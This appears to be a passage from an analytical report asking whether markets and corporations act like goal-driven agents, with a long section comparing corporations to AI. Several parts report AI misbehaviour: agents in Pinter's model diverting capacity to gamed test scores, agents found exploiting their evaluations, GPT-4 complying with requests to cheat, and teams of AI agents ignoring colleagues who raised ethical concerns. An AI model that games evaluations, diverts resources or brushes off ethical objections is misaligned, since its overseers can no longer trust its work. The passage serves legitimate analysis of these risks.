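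Like the other systems in this report, a market summarises information. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the standard example in 1945. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin goes up, and manufacturers on other continents use less of it without knowing what happened. The price is all the information they need for that decision. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a coarse-graining, meaning a simplified picture that keeps some details of a situation and throws away the rest.

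Some people can get rich from the details that go missing. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, where it was stored before shipment, learned to mix poor grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a better grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed but found it hard to explain how a technical-looking system was cheating them.

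Farrell and Shalizi conclude that markets and bureaucracies, like existing AI, "lack anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality". They suggest studying instead what information each system discards and who benefits when it is discarded. For the grain trade, these are better questions than what the market wanted, because a historian can answer them from the elevator owners' records. But the answers don't settle whether a market as a whole pushes some quantity upwards, a question economists have a good deal to say about.

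### A weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction

Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, describes the usual view of an industry with many competing firms, which is that each firm pursues its own profit but the market behaves as if an agent were maximising social welfare. This is the modern version of Smith's claim, and it raises the question of how to add up different people's welfare.

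Takashi Negishi answered it in 1960. His theorem covers markets in which nobody is big enough to move prices, people affect one another only through prices, and each extra unit of a good adds a little less to a person's satisfaction than the one before. The distribution of goods in equilibrium then maximises the sum

λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + …

where *u* is a person's utility, a number for how satisfied they are, and λ is a weight. A person's weight is 1 divided by the extra utility that they would get from one more pound. This works because, after weighting, everybody's last pound adds exactly 1 to the sum. Taking a pound's worth of goods from one person and giving it to another can't raise the total.

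Suppose Ruth owns 12 loaves and 6 pints of milk, and Omar owns 6 pints of milk. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their loaves plus the logarithm of their pints. Loaves and pints will trade at the same price, say £1, so Ruth's goods are worth £18 and Omar's £6. After trading, Ruth has 9 of each and Omar has 3. Another pound would add 1/9 to Ruth's utility and 1/3 to Omar's, so their weights, which are the reciprocals, are 9 and 3. An observer might say that the market cares three times as much about Ruth. If Omar had owned all the milk from the start, each would have had goods worth £12, their weights would have been equal, and they would have finished with 6 of each good.

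The weights therefore reflect wealth. No one in the market chose them, and an economist can work them out only after finding the equilibrium. They also depend on the scale used to measure utility. The firm prediction in Negishi's theorem is that once Ruth and Omar have finished trading, nobody could make Omar better off without making Ruth worse off. Even this fails on Alexander's lake, because the fish farms harm one another through the water and not through prices.

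### Two water companies

Many markets have only a few firms, each big enough to move the price. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed the simplest case, in which two owners of mineral springs each decide how much water to sell.

The companies produce *q*₁ and *q*₂ crates a day, or *Q* in total. More water on sale means a lower price, so each crate sells for 12 − *Q* pounds more than it cost. If the second company makes 4 crates, the first earns *q*₁ × (8 − *q*₁) pounds, which is greatest when *q*₁ is also 4. The same is true with the companies swapped. When both make 4 crates, neither can earn more by changing its output alone, and each earns £16 a day.

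The companies could earn more by cooperating. If each made 3 crates, each would earn £18, and their joint profit of £36 would be the highest possible. But either company could then raise its output to 4 and earn £20, leaving the other with £15. Buyers would like far more water. Total surplus, which is what buyers would be willing to pay for the water minus what it cost to make, keeps rising until the companies produce 12 crates in total and earn nothing.

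The pair nevertheless behaves as if it were maximising something. The quantity is

12*Q* − (*Q*² + *q*₁² + *q*₂²)/2

which is a potential function like the one on the lake. When one company goes from 3 crates to 4, for instance, its profit rises by £2 and the potential rises from 45 to 47.

| Crates from each company | Total | Joint profit | Total surplus | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | £36 | £54 | 45 |
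| 4 | 8 | £32 | £64 | 48 |
| 5 | 10 | £20 | £70 | 45 |
| 6 | 12 | £0 | £72 | 36 |

The potential equals total surplus, 12*Q* − *Q*²/2, minus half the sum of the squares of the two outputs. If there were only one company, the potential would equal that company's profit. If many identical companies shared the market, the subtracted part would almost vanish, leaving total surplus. The two water companies therefore fall between the textbook monopolist and the textbook competitive industry, and the quantity they raise has no ordinary name. Monderer and Shapley used a similar example in *Potential Games*, asked what the firms were jointly trying to maximise, and admitted that they had no answer.

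The water companies may not be jointly trying to do anything. Yildiz's (2024) lecture notes, *Potential Games*, list Cournot's companies alongside the prisoner's dilemma as cases where players respond to incentives as though they shared one payoff, despite considerable conflict. If a regulator let the water companies merge, they would immediately cut output to 6 crates. The potential would fall from 48 to 45, but both sets of owners would be better off.

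Slade worked out exactly when rival firms look, from the outside, like a single decision-maker. For smoothly varying outputs like these, the test is whether each company affects the other's incentives equally. The water market passes because one more crate from either company takes £1 off what the other would gain from slightly raising its own output. The famous brand and its imitator fail because the imitator wants to match the brand, while the brand wants to differ. Slade also found that where a potential exists, any equilibrium that doesn't maximise it is generally unstable, so a small disturbance would tend to drive the firms away from that equilibrium. The as-if goal therefore has some predictive use, since someone who knew the potential could say which equilibrium the companies were likely to settle in, even if neither company knew about it.

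### Why a market isn't one big shopper

Economists who study whole countries often simplify by treating millions of households as one "representative agent" who earns the nation's income and spends it sensibly. But a group of sensible people does not always behave like one sensible person, as an example with just two people who drink tea and coffee can show.

Priya and Tom each spend £12 a week at the same café. Priya always buys six coffees before any tea, and Tom always buys six teas before any coffee. One week, coffee costs £2 and tea £1. Priya buys six coffees. Tom buys six teas and, with the £6 left over, three coffees. Together they buy nine coffees and six teas. The next week, the prices are swapped. Priya buys six coffees and three teas, and Tom buys six teas, for a total of six coffees and nine teas.

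Together they bought more coffee when coffee cost more. In the first week they spent £24 on 9 coffees and 6 teas, though they could have bought the second week's drinks for £21, so a single shopper making these purchases would seem to prefer the first week's drinks. By the same reasoning, the second week's purchases show the opposite preference. But neither Priya's nor Tom's preferences changed. The price change altered how much of their favourite drink each could afford, and they spend spare money differently.

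In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that consumers' rationality places almost no restrictions on a market's *excess demand*, the amount by which what people want to buy at given prices exceeds what is for sale. If all consumers are rational in the usual sense, excess demand changes smoothly with prices, stays the same if all prices double, and has a total value of zero across all goods. Any pattern that meets these three conditions could come from some economy of rational consumers, at least while no price is close to zero. Such an economy might have several equilibria, or prices that never settle down.

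In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman used results like these to attack the representative agent. Kirman argued that even if a model with one imaginary household fits the past, real households may react to a new policy differently from the imaginary one. The imaginary household can also prefer one situation to another when every real household prefers the reverse, so a government that relied on the model to decide what people wanted could make every one of them worse off.

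The theorem describes what could happen, which may be far from what usually happens. If everyone spent an extra pound in the same way, whatever their income, shifting money between people would not affect total demand, and one imaginary shopper could represent them all. Real people don't spend like that, but the differences between them may still help make total demand regular. In the 1990s Werner Hildenbrand found that households in British and French surveys varied more in their spending as incomes rose, which is enough to make total demand for a good fall when its price goes up. So agent language may work tolerably for the market in bread, but justifying it takes evidence about actual households, not just the assumption that each of them is rational.

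### A market that nobody can exploit

Financial markets are very hard to exploit, which led John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, to ask what the market's utility function is. As he explained in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview, the question followed naturally from *coherence theorems*. According to these theorems, roughly, a system must behave as if it were maximising a utility function if nobody can exploit it in certain ways. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea can be exploited, because they will pay a penny for each swap and go round in circles until the money is gone.

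Wentworth originally argued that a market has no utility function. A market can lack a preference between two situations, meaning that it won't move from either to the other, and nobody can exploit it for refusing to trade. This can happen because the market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among investors. After several good years for shares, bold investors hold more of the wealth and cautious ones less. Even if prices then returned to where they began, an outsider who offered the market the same deal as before could get a different response. The market as a whole has no preference between the old and new distributions of wealth, because the investors who are ahead won't agree to give their gains back.

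Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a co-author named David imagine choosing pizzas together, with each able to veto any change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it most. Wentworth will therefore block a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David will block a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can be stuck with mushroom, even though allowing both changes would have got them to pepperoni.

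They can solve this with a contract. Before any offers arrive, John agrees to give up his veto with some probability, and David does the same. They set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. If people keep signing such contracts as long as they benefit, the gaps in the group's preferences close, and the group ends up acting like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth credits the argument to "Nate", the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whose debate with him appears in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. *Why Not Subagents?* also teases economists who deny that markets have a representative agent, suggesting that if they are right, somebody could get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

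The essay lists several weak points. John and David might disagree about which pizzas they are likely to be offered, in which case no single set of odds may suit both. They might later learn something that makes the contract a bad deal. The argument also assumes that people can sign any contract they like and that bargaining doesn't break down. In real markets, the most valuable contracts are often missing. Nobody can buy insurance against being born poor, and few people can insure against their trade becoming obsolete.

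A related result in economics fits well with Negishi's theorem. If people could insure against everything and agreed about the odds, surprises would leave their relative weights unchanged, and one utility function would describe the market from year to year. In actual markets, wealth shifts in ways that nobody insured against, and the weights shift with it. Both of Wentworth's answers therefore seem right, one for actual markets and the other for an ideal that they approach only in places. Even in the ideal market, traders would only have to keep their contracts, and nobody would have to know the market's utility function.

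### Growth, wages and misaligned AI

Two papers from 2026 apply these ways of thinking to AI. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that people must align the economy with human values before they can align AI with them. They belong to the post-growth movement, whose members think rich countries should stop pursuing growth in GDP, the total value of what a country produces. Their warning concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. Anyone who develops it "within an economy where the goal is endless economic growth", they argue, would be training it to pursue exponential growth, possibly sacrificing humanity in the process.

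Some people do want GDP to rise. China's government announces a growth target most years, and ministers elsewhere promise growth at elections. Companies mostly want profit instead, and AI developers train their models to write working code, pass tests and please users. Something would have to turn those aims into a machine whose goal is to raise GDP. The incentives that O'Neill and colleagues list (competition, profit and speed) might well lead a developer to neglect safety, but they give nobody a reason to build such a machine.

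O'Neill and colleagues also note that growth rates have fallen steadily in wealthy countries, which fits poorly with the idea that the economy pursues growth. Their strongest mechanism, the *rebound effect*, doesn't depend on that idea. When a factory becomes more efficient, people produce and consume more, so resource use may fall much less than expected. This requires only lower costs and customers who buy more when prices fall. A cap on resource use, which is one of the paper's proposals, would limit the effect without giving the economy a new goal.

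*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes an economy that has no goal but can still go badly. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent cares partly about the company's expected profit and partly about a score that is worth nothing to the owner, such as a pass on a test that the agent has gamed. The agent diverts capacity to the score until the last unit spent there is worth as much to it as the last unit spent on useful work. Pinter's agents have goals by definition, whereas Farrell and Shalizi deny that existing AI has intentions. He cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found AI agents exploiting their evaluations in a coding environment.

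Suppose all the agents start diverting more capacity away from useful work. Companies then want fewer employees, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so each agent has a reason to return some capacity to it. Pinter calls this price discipline, although nobody in the model detects or punishes the diversion. Workers also bear part of the cost through lower wages, even though they did nothing wrong.

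Diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that would destroy much of what everyone produces, and this effect can overwhelm the first. A disaster cuts profits but doesn't change the agents' scores. An agent that expects the others to divert a lot therefore expects to gain little from honest work, and diverts more itself.

In Pinter's illustration, the same economy has three equilibria, in which the agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. Small errors in what the agents expect die out around the lowest and highest of these, but grow around the middle one. Under the model's risk formula, the chance of disaster is about 14% in the best case and nearly 99% in the worst, and a disaster destroys 99% of output. Pinter chose these values to show that several equilibria are possible. The agents have the same aims in all three, and only their expectations of how much the others will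 divert are different.

Both of Land's circuits appear here, and neither requires capital or the market to want anything. Wages act like the thermostat, and the fear of disaster acts like the microphone. Pinter writes Γ for the further diversion that one extra unit of diversion causes through the risk of disaster, after wages have adjusted. When Γ is below 1, that unit raises diversion by a total of 1/(1 − Γ) units, so a Γ of one half doubles the original increase. When Γ is above 1, agents who expect a little more diversion respond with a still larger increase.

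In the model, market discipline also depends heavily on what the agents want. Agents that put a low enough weight on the score divert nothing, so a misaligned agent needn't misbehave. But no fall in wages would affect agents that cared only about the score. Pinter also assumes that companies can't produce anything without useful AI work, which guarantees that agents that care about profit will never divert everything. Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic parameter values, and their central answers implied a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence, because the models were estimating how badly systems like themselves would behave, and Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory.

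Owners in the model tend to install too much AI because each counts its own returns and ignores the risk it adds for everybody else. A tax on AI capacity would discourage this, but it can backfire when there is more than one industry. In an example with software and consumer devices, more AI in the device industry increases both diversion there and the output of devices. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so the agents in software companies go back to useful work. Diversion falls in the economy as a whole, and people are better off. A small tax on AI capacity therefore lowers welfare if it falls on the device industry, but raises welfare if it falls on the software industry.

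## The corporation as slow AI: the comparison and its critics

Companies own AI systems in Pinter's model, but Charles Stross thinks that companies practically are AI systems, and have been for centuries. He made the case in December 2017 at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual gathering of hackers in Germany. Stross had written novels about superintelligent machines, but he told the audience that he saw little sign of human-like, self-directed AI coming soon. He thought history would be a better guide to the future, because we could learn from the "very old, very slow" AIs that we call corporations.

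### An artificial person with replaceable parts

Stross dates the arrival of this AI to sometime between 1553 and 1844. In 1844, Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act let anyone register a company for a fee. Before that, founders had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. The company was then a legal person, separate from its founders. Stross read out an eighteenth-century lawyer's definition of a corporation as many individuals united into one body that never dies and can act in several respects like an individual. He then asked whether that sounded like software.

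He compared the people inside a company to the cells of a body, because each can be replaced. A company keeps an employee only until software can do the job more efficiently. Even a chief executive is removed if he damages the company, as the film producer Harvey Weinstein had just been.

Every company has an overt goal, such as making electric cars, brewing beer or selling life insurance. According to Stross, companies also share an implicit goal of generating revenue, and a company that fails at it goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Usually the overt goal serves the implicit one, as when a car company makes money by making cars. But sometimes managers try to secure revenue by changing the company's surroundings. Cars sell better in sprawling suburbs than in dense cities with good trams, so car companies have paid lobbyists, and sometimes bribes, to get laws that favour cars.

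Governments appoint regulators to keep companies in check, and Stross described two ways this fails. Some regulators come from the industry they oversee and go on serving it. Others act too late. The European rule that makes websites warn visitors about cookies would have been a good idea in the mid-1990s, he said, but it appeared in 2011, when advertisers already had other ways of tracking people.

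Revenue can't be quite the right goal, because a shop that sold £20 notes for £19 could have high revenue and soon be bankrupt. Elsewhere in the talk Stross mentions the return on shareholders' investment, which is closer. The threat of bankruptcy also explains less than he suggests. Bankruptcy removes companies that can't cover their costs, so most of those still trading probably can, but covering costs doesn't require making as much money as possible. How closely companies pursue profit is an empirical question, and Stross himself adds that real companies have several aims at once, including expansion and whatever the person in charge happens to want.

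When someone in the audience asked whether he meant the comparison literally, Stross answered "almost literally" and brought up the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules to answer Chinese questions in Chinese. People outside think he speaks the language. Stross sees little difference between software that follows the rules and people who do. But a company's staff, unlike the man in the room, usually know roughly what the company is doing, so they can object to it, leak documents or resign.

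### What Stross expected from software

Stross's predictions about AI start from a decision in the 1990s to pay for the web with advertising. A week has only 168 hours, so companies that sell advertising compete for people's limited time and need to learn what holds each person's attention. People notice threats quickly, so the companies' software ends up showing them things that frighten or anger them.

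From there he predicted propaganda aimed at individual voters, and fake video so convincing that by 2027 nobody could trust footage without a cryptographic signature from the camera. He also expected apps that would track the user's face and adjust themselves to be more addictive. His last example was an app that would use location data to assemble mobs against chosen victims. He said its developer could be "just a Paperclip Maximizer doing what it does" rather than an extremist or a hostile state.

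Convincing fake video did become cheap before 2027. His doubts about self-directed AI look less convincing now that businesses use teams of AI agents to plan and carry out projects. But the predictions depend mainly on who pays for the software. If advertisers pay for attention, companies will build software to capture it, whether or not corporations resemble AI.

### Chiang's devil

Earlier the same month, another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, had used the comparison to explain why people fear AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists take this seriously because the AI they imagine behaves like companies they know, which already grow as fast as they can and ignore the damage. Uber, for example, recruited more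 drivers by persuading people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings.

According to Chiang, the strawberry machine lacks *insight*, the psychologists' term for recognising one's own condition. Most adults can step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people who run companies can do this too, but Chiang argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for it and trains them to let the market decide what is good.

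But a machine might understand that its makers would be horrified by the strawberry fields and carry on anyway, because its only goal is to grow strawberries. Chiang writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that the fields aren't in its own interest, but for this machine they would be. His remedy makes more sense for companies, because executives have children, neighbours and reputations, and showing them what their company is doing may change their minds.

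### Joe and Apple

Phil Goetz had compared corporations to AI on LessWrong some years earlier and drawn a more hopeful conclusion. In *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), Goetz imagines an AI that uses people as components, then points out that most readers probably belong to one already. He notes that companies seem to value much the same things as people, including loyalty, alliances, status and independence. If something so unlike a human body develops human values, perhaps competition and a certain level of intelligence produce those values in anything, including machines.

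Goetz argues that employees' personal values do not explain how a corporation behaves. His example is an imaginary Apple employee called Joe, who wants more money for Joe. If Joe were imposing his own values on the company, Apple would give its money to him. Instead, Apple behaves as if it wanted more money for Apple.

One commenter replied that Apple's money belongs to its shareholders, who want it for themselves just as Joe does, so the company's goal is no mystery. Others doubted that the values were so similar because, unlike people, companies don't get bored, rarely give each other anything without expecting a return, and can merge. Another commenter pointed out that allies, status and resources are useful for almost any purpose. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because even a paperclip maximiser would want them, and it would share no other values with us.

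 Goetz himself admitted that he had used the term "UFAI" more for emotional impact than because he thought it accurate.

### Stars and power stations

In his reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, Alexander accepts that companies and superintelligent machines are alike, since both are non-human optimisers, but he denies that the likeness is evidence against AI risk. He points out that stars and fusion power stations work on the same principle, and nobody would argue that because stars are the real fusion power stations, people will never build one.

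Alexander also distrusts Chiang's diagnosis. He is a psychiatrist, and describes amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she secretly hates them herself, and are shocked to learn that the husband was abusing the children. A fear can resemble the frightened person's own faults and still be correct. The history doesn't fit the diagnosis either, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the argument about AI before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

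A commenter called komponisto replied that Alexander had missed the point, and that Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons billionaires think AI is, which doesn't imply that AI is safe. Chiang later made a similar point in an interview with Ezra Klein, saying that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism".

The essay does go further than komponisto allows. Chiang writes that the fears may be sincere without reflecting a real threat, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon worries him far more than a machine waking up. Perrigo's *Time* profile, *Ted Chiang*, quotes him calling self-improving superintelligence "a really interesting story idea" and saying he finds it "jarring" that people expect it to happen.

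Komponisto is right that Alexander does not address the case against capitalism. Chiang's dismissal of AI risk has much less support. He remarks on how little AI could do in 2017, and his main argument is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it might equally well mean a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems. But as another commenter observed, someone who thinks every form is equally likely has no reason to suppose most of them are safe.

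### Designing an aircraft and playing Go

Yudkowsky thinks people should compare companies and superintelligences one ability at a time. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, his entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, does this in some detail.

Companies far surpass individuals at work that can be divided among many people. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the company's. Other problems are harder to divide. If Microsoft had entered its strongest Go player against the world champion in 2010, the rest of its staff would have added little, and the champion would still have won. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World", a large number of people working together online.

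Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Employees can often see a better plan than the one their company is following. A company's share price may also collapse after it does something stupid, which suggests that investors saw a mistake its managers had missed.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show why adding people helps so little. Suppose each person's ideas vary in quality around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a team always picks its best idea. The best idea then averages about 131 with ten people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand. Miles's own simulation gave smaller gains, but there too each tenfold increase in staff added less than the one before.

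The model overestimates what companies can do, because it assumes that colleagues have independent ideas and that managers recognise the best one. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to a commentator but turned out to be brilliant. Miles argues that somebody in a company of human Go players might have suggested the move, but the others would almost certainly have rejected it.

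Companies also can't think faster than the people in them. Miles compares a company to a parcel of disks in the post, which may deliver more data per day than a slow internet connection even though the first byte takes days to arrive. A company similarly does an enormous amount of work but reacts slowly, which Miles thinks is a large part of why governments can sometimes keep up with it.

A company's ability to improve itself is also limited. It can reorganise its departments but can't redesign its employees' brains, and Yudkowsky notes that attempts at reform often just add bureaucracy. A commenter on Goetz's post objected that companies do improve, and that one using modern methods would quickly outmanoeuvre its rivals in the 1950s, even with 1950s technology. That is plausible, but when improvement takes decades, everyone else has time to respond.

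### Staff who would refuse

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that a company's own members will tolerate only so much. He writes that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but that even their employees might balk at being turned into paperclips. An executive may also pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison. Managers who had a rival's chief executive murdered, for example, would stand trial, while much of the benefit would go to the shareholders.

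This protects people best against harms that would also reach the staff, so it did much less for smokers. Companies also face outside pressure from governments, customers and other companies of similar size, all made up of people who think at the same speed.

The paperclip machine in the comparison has none of these limits. It thinks quickly, cooperates perfectly with its own copies, and may gain a decisive lead over its rivals if improving its own mind makes it more capable fast enough. Yudkowsky's list is good evidence that no company resembles such a machine very closely, but it doesn't cover whether anyone will build one.

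### A warning, a forecast and a dismissal

Chiang, and Stross for much of his talk, call corporations slow AIs to warn us about corporations. They need evidence that companies sacrifice things people value to make money, and that regulators fail to stop them. They don't need any premise about AI, because the complaint against the car industry would be just as strong if computers didn't exist. Someone who adds that companies are the *real* danger does need one. Yudkowsky calls that addition derailing, unless the speaker has already shown that superintelligent machines are harmless or very unlikely.

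Others use the comparison to forecast how AI will behave. In a discussion of an essay by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, one commenter pointed out that people have used laws and regulation to try to align corporations for hundreds of years, and called the record worrying. The forecast works only if whatever makes companies hard to control also applies to AI. Slow regulation is a good candidate for such a shared cause, since a government that takes eight years to rule on Uber will struggle with software that changes every month.

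A machine that is faster than a company and has no reluctant employees would be harder to restrain. These differences strengthen this gloomy forecast, but they weaken the cheerful one Miles set out to examine, that our experience of controlling companies can teach us to control AI.

The comparison can also serve to dismiss AI risk. Katja Grace gives a careful version of this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), where "x-risk" means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Grace takes the usual argument for worrying about AI and replaces "AI" with "corporation". In this version, companies are likely to pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Those goals are likely to conflict with human values because "maximise revenue" is much easier to specify than everything people care about. Companies are also more capable than individuals, so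 they will accumulate power until they control the future. Since we don't generally expect companies to wipe us out, Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

One could answer that companies are made of people, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI should then include these differences. That is a fair demand, and Yudkowsky's comparison largely meets it. To dismiss AI risk by comparing AI to companies, someone would also have to show that whatever has restrained companies will restrain AI. Grace doesn't claim this, and still considers AI risk a reasonable concern, but doesn't think disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

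The choice of companies as the example also matters. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the most powerful human organisations are states. Some of them have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them. Companies might have done the same if governments had let them, so they may have been relatively harmless partly because something stronger held them back.

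### When the staff are software

Miles left companies that use AI out of his comparison to keep it simple, but leaving them out is becoming harder. Stross remarked that companies keep people only while software is worse. Lichtenberg (2026) later made the point more bluntly in *The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero*. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. It could copy a good worker at will, without the hiring and training that hold back today's companies.

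Such a company would no longer face the speed limit Miles described, except when a decision needed a human signature. Self-improvement would also be easier, because managers can replace every copy of an AI model with a better one at once, while they can't upgrade their employees' brains.

The contrast between aircraft design and Go seems to hold. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams, using the same amount of computing for each. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step constrained the next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse. An agent working alone remembers everything it has done, while agents in a team have to condense what they know into messages. Teams might do better if a company paid for more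 computing.

But a company with AI staff can also avoid the problem by buying a better player. Google, for example, owned AlphaGo, which made the move that no committee would have chosen.

The safeguard of staff who refuse looks less secure when the staff are AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, with higher numbers earning more money. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time and the language model GPT-4 complied 93%. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and explicitly forbidding it to cheat reduced its compliance significantly. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an AI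 employee will refuse whenever a person would.

Employees who do object may not change anything. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve jobs to single AI agents and to teams of agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten of the jobs were business plans based on cases in which US regulators had taken action against a company. In one, a regional bank wanted to grow and raise its profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending.

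The teams' plans were better for business but further from the ethical principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Human raters who didn't know which plans came from teams gave the teams' plans an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, against 0.72 for the single agents' plans. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended not to consider who might get hurt. Some agents with a wider view raised concerns by email, but other agents ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them.

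When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference nearly disappeared in the business plans and a hospital task. It was just as large in a news recommendation task, where misinformation attracted more views. The two OpenAI models they tried showed no similar overall gap, so teams of AI agents don't always behave worse than single agents. The experiment did not include human consultants for comparison.

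Copying creates a further difficulty because it makes employees' decisions less independent. If twenty employees learn of a fraud and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 88%. If the twenty are copies of one AI system and all judge the case alike, either all of them report it or none do, so the chance stays at 10%. With real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between, because they have different tasks and see different information. In the business-plan experiment, for example, the same model objected in some roles but not in others.

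A company with AI staff would still face rivals, customers and a government, and a court could still punish any human directors. Its rivals could speed up by using AI staff too, but a court case would take about as long as it does now.

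## Whether real firms have goals and pursue them

A company makes decisions as a group, unlike a market or the fish farmers who pollute the lake in Alexander's example. Its directors approve a budget, set targets for the year and vote on what to do when a target looks out of reach. If any social system can be a goal-holder, a company should be one. But the goal might belong only to the people in the company, and companies might also be rather bad at pursuing it.

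### Boards with opinions of their own

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation is an agent because it has an "internal decision structure", meaning an organisation chart and rules for what counts as the company's decision. French thought this structure turns individuals' acts and intentions into a corporate decision, according to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026). Suppose a bank's loan committee turns down a builder. One member expects the builder to go bust, another dislikes him, and the third wants the meeting to end. Under the bank's rules, their three votes count as the bank's refusal, and the recorded reason is that the loan exceeded a limit.

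Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a fuller theory in *Group Agency* (2011). List defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A well-organised firm, court or government can meet this definition, and its views can differ from its members' views. For example, suppose three directors agree that they should close a factory only if demand is falling and they can't adapt the factory to make something else. If one director accepts both conditions and the other two each accept a different one, majority votes on each condition would commit the firm to both, even though two of the three directors think the factory should stay open.

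| Director | Is demand falling? | Is the factory impossible to adapt? | Should it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for closing the factory and a majority votes against closing it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent answers for every combination of sensible individual views if it counts members equally and treats every question alike. A board that has to justify itself to lenders might therefore vote only on the reasons and accept what follows from them. It would then close the factory, although two of the three directors think it should stay open.

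The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez replied to French that a company's actions always begin with its members. Anna, Ben and Chloe cast the votes, and somebody else writes the redundancy letters. Velasquez later added that beliefs and purposes literally exist only in a conscious mind. In his view a company has neither, though we can speak as if it did, because it resembles a person in some ways or because the law requires us to treat it like one.

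Velasquez and List could agree on every fact about the factory and still disagree about whether the company decided to close it. A goal-holder doesn't need consciousness if it only has to represent an aim and choose actions because they serve it. A budget represents an aim, and managers cancel projects that would exceed it. A board can also respond to a planned tax before it takes effect, which neither the germs nor the lake could do. But a budget has no effect unless people read it and act on it, and Velasquez is right that they may not.

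### What the law asks of directors

The duties of American company directors come mainly from state law. The case most quoted for the common belief that the law obliges companies to maximise profit is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, saying that he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. Michigan's Supreme Court ordered the company to pay shareholders about $19 million, and wrote that a business corporation exists primarily for their profit. But it let Ford go ahead with an expensive new plant, because judges are not business experts.

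Courts have mostly followed the second half of that ruling. Under the *business judgment rule*, they presume that directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest are serving the company. In 1968 a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because the club's president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install floodlights. Every other major league team sold more tickets by holding night games. Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. An Illinois court left the decision to him and his fellow directors.

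Delaware, where most large American companies register, is stricter in some situations. Directors who sell control of a company must generally get shareholders the best price they can. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled that the directors of Craigslist, a for-profit company with an outside shareholder, could not openly reject the aim of increasing its value to shareholders. Founders who want another purpose can register a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against that purpose.

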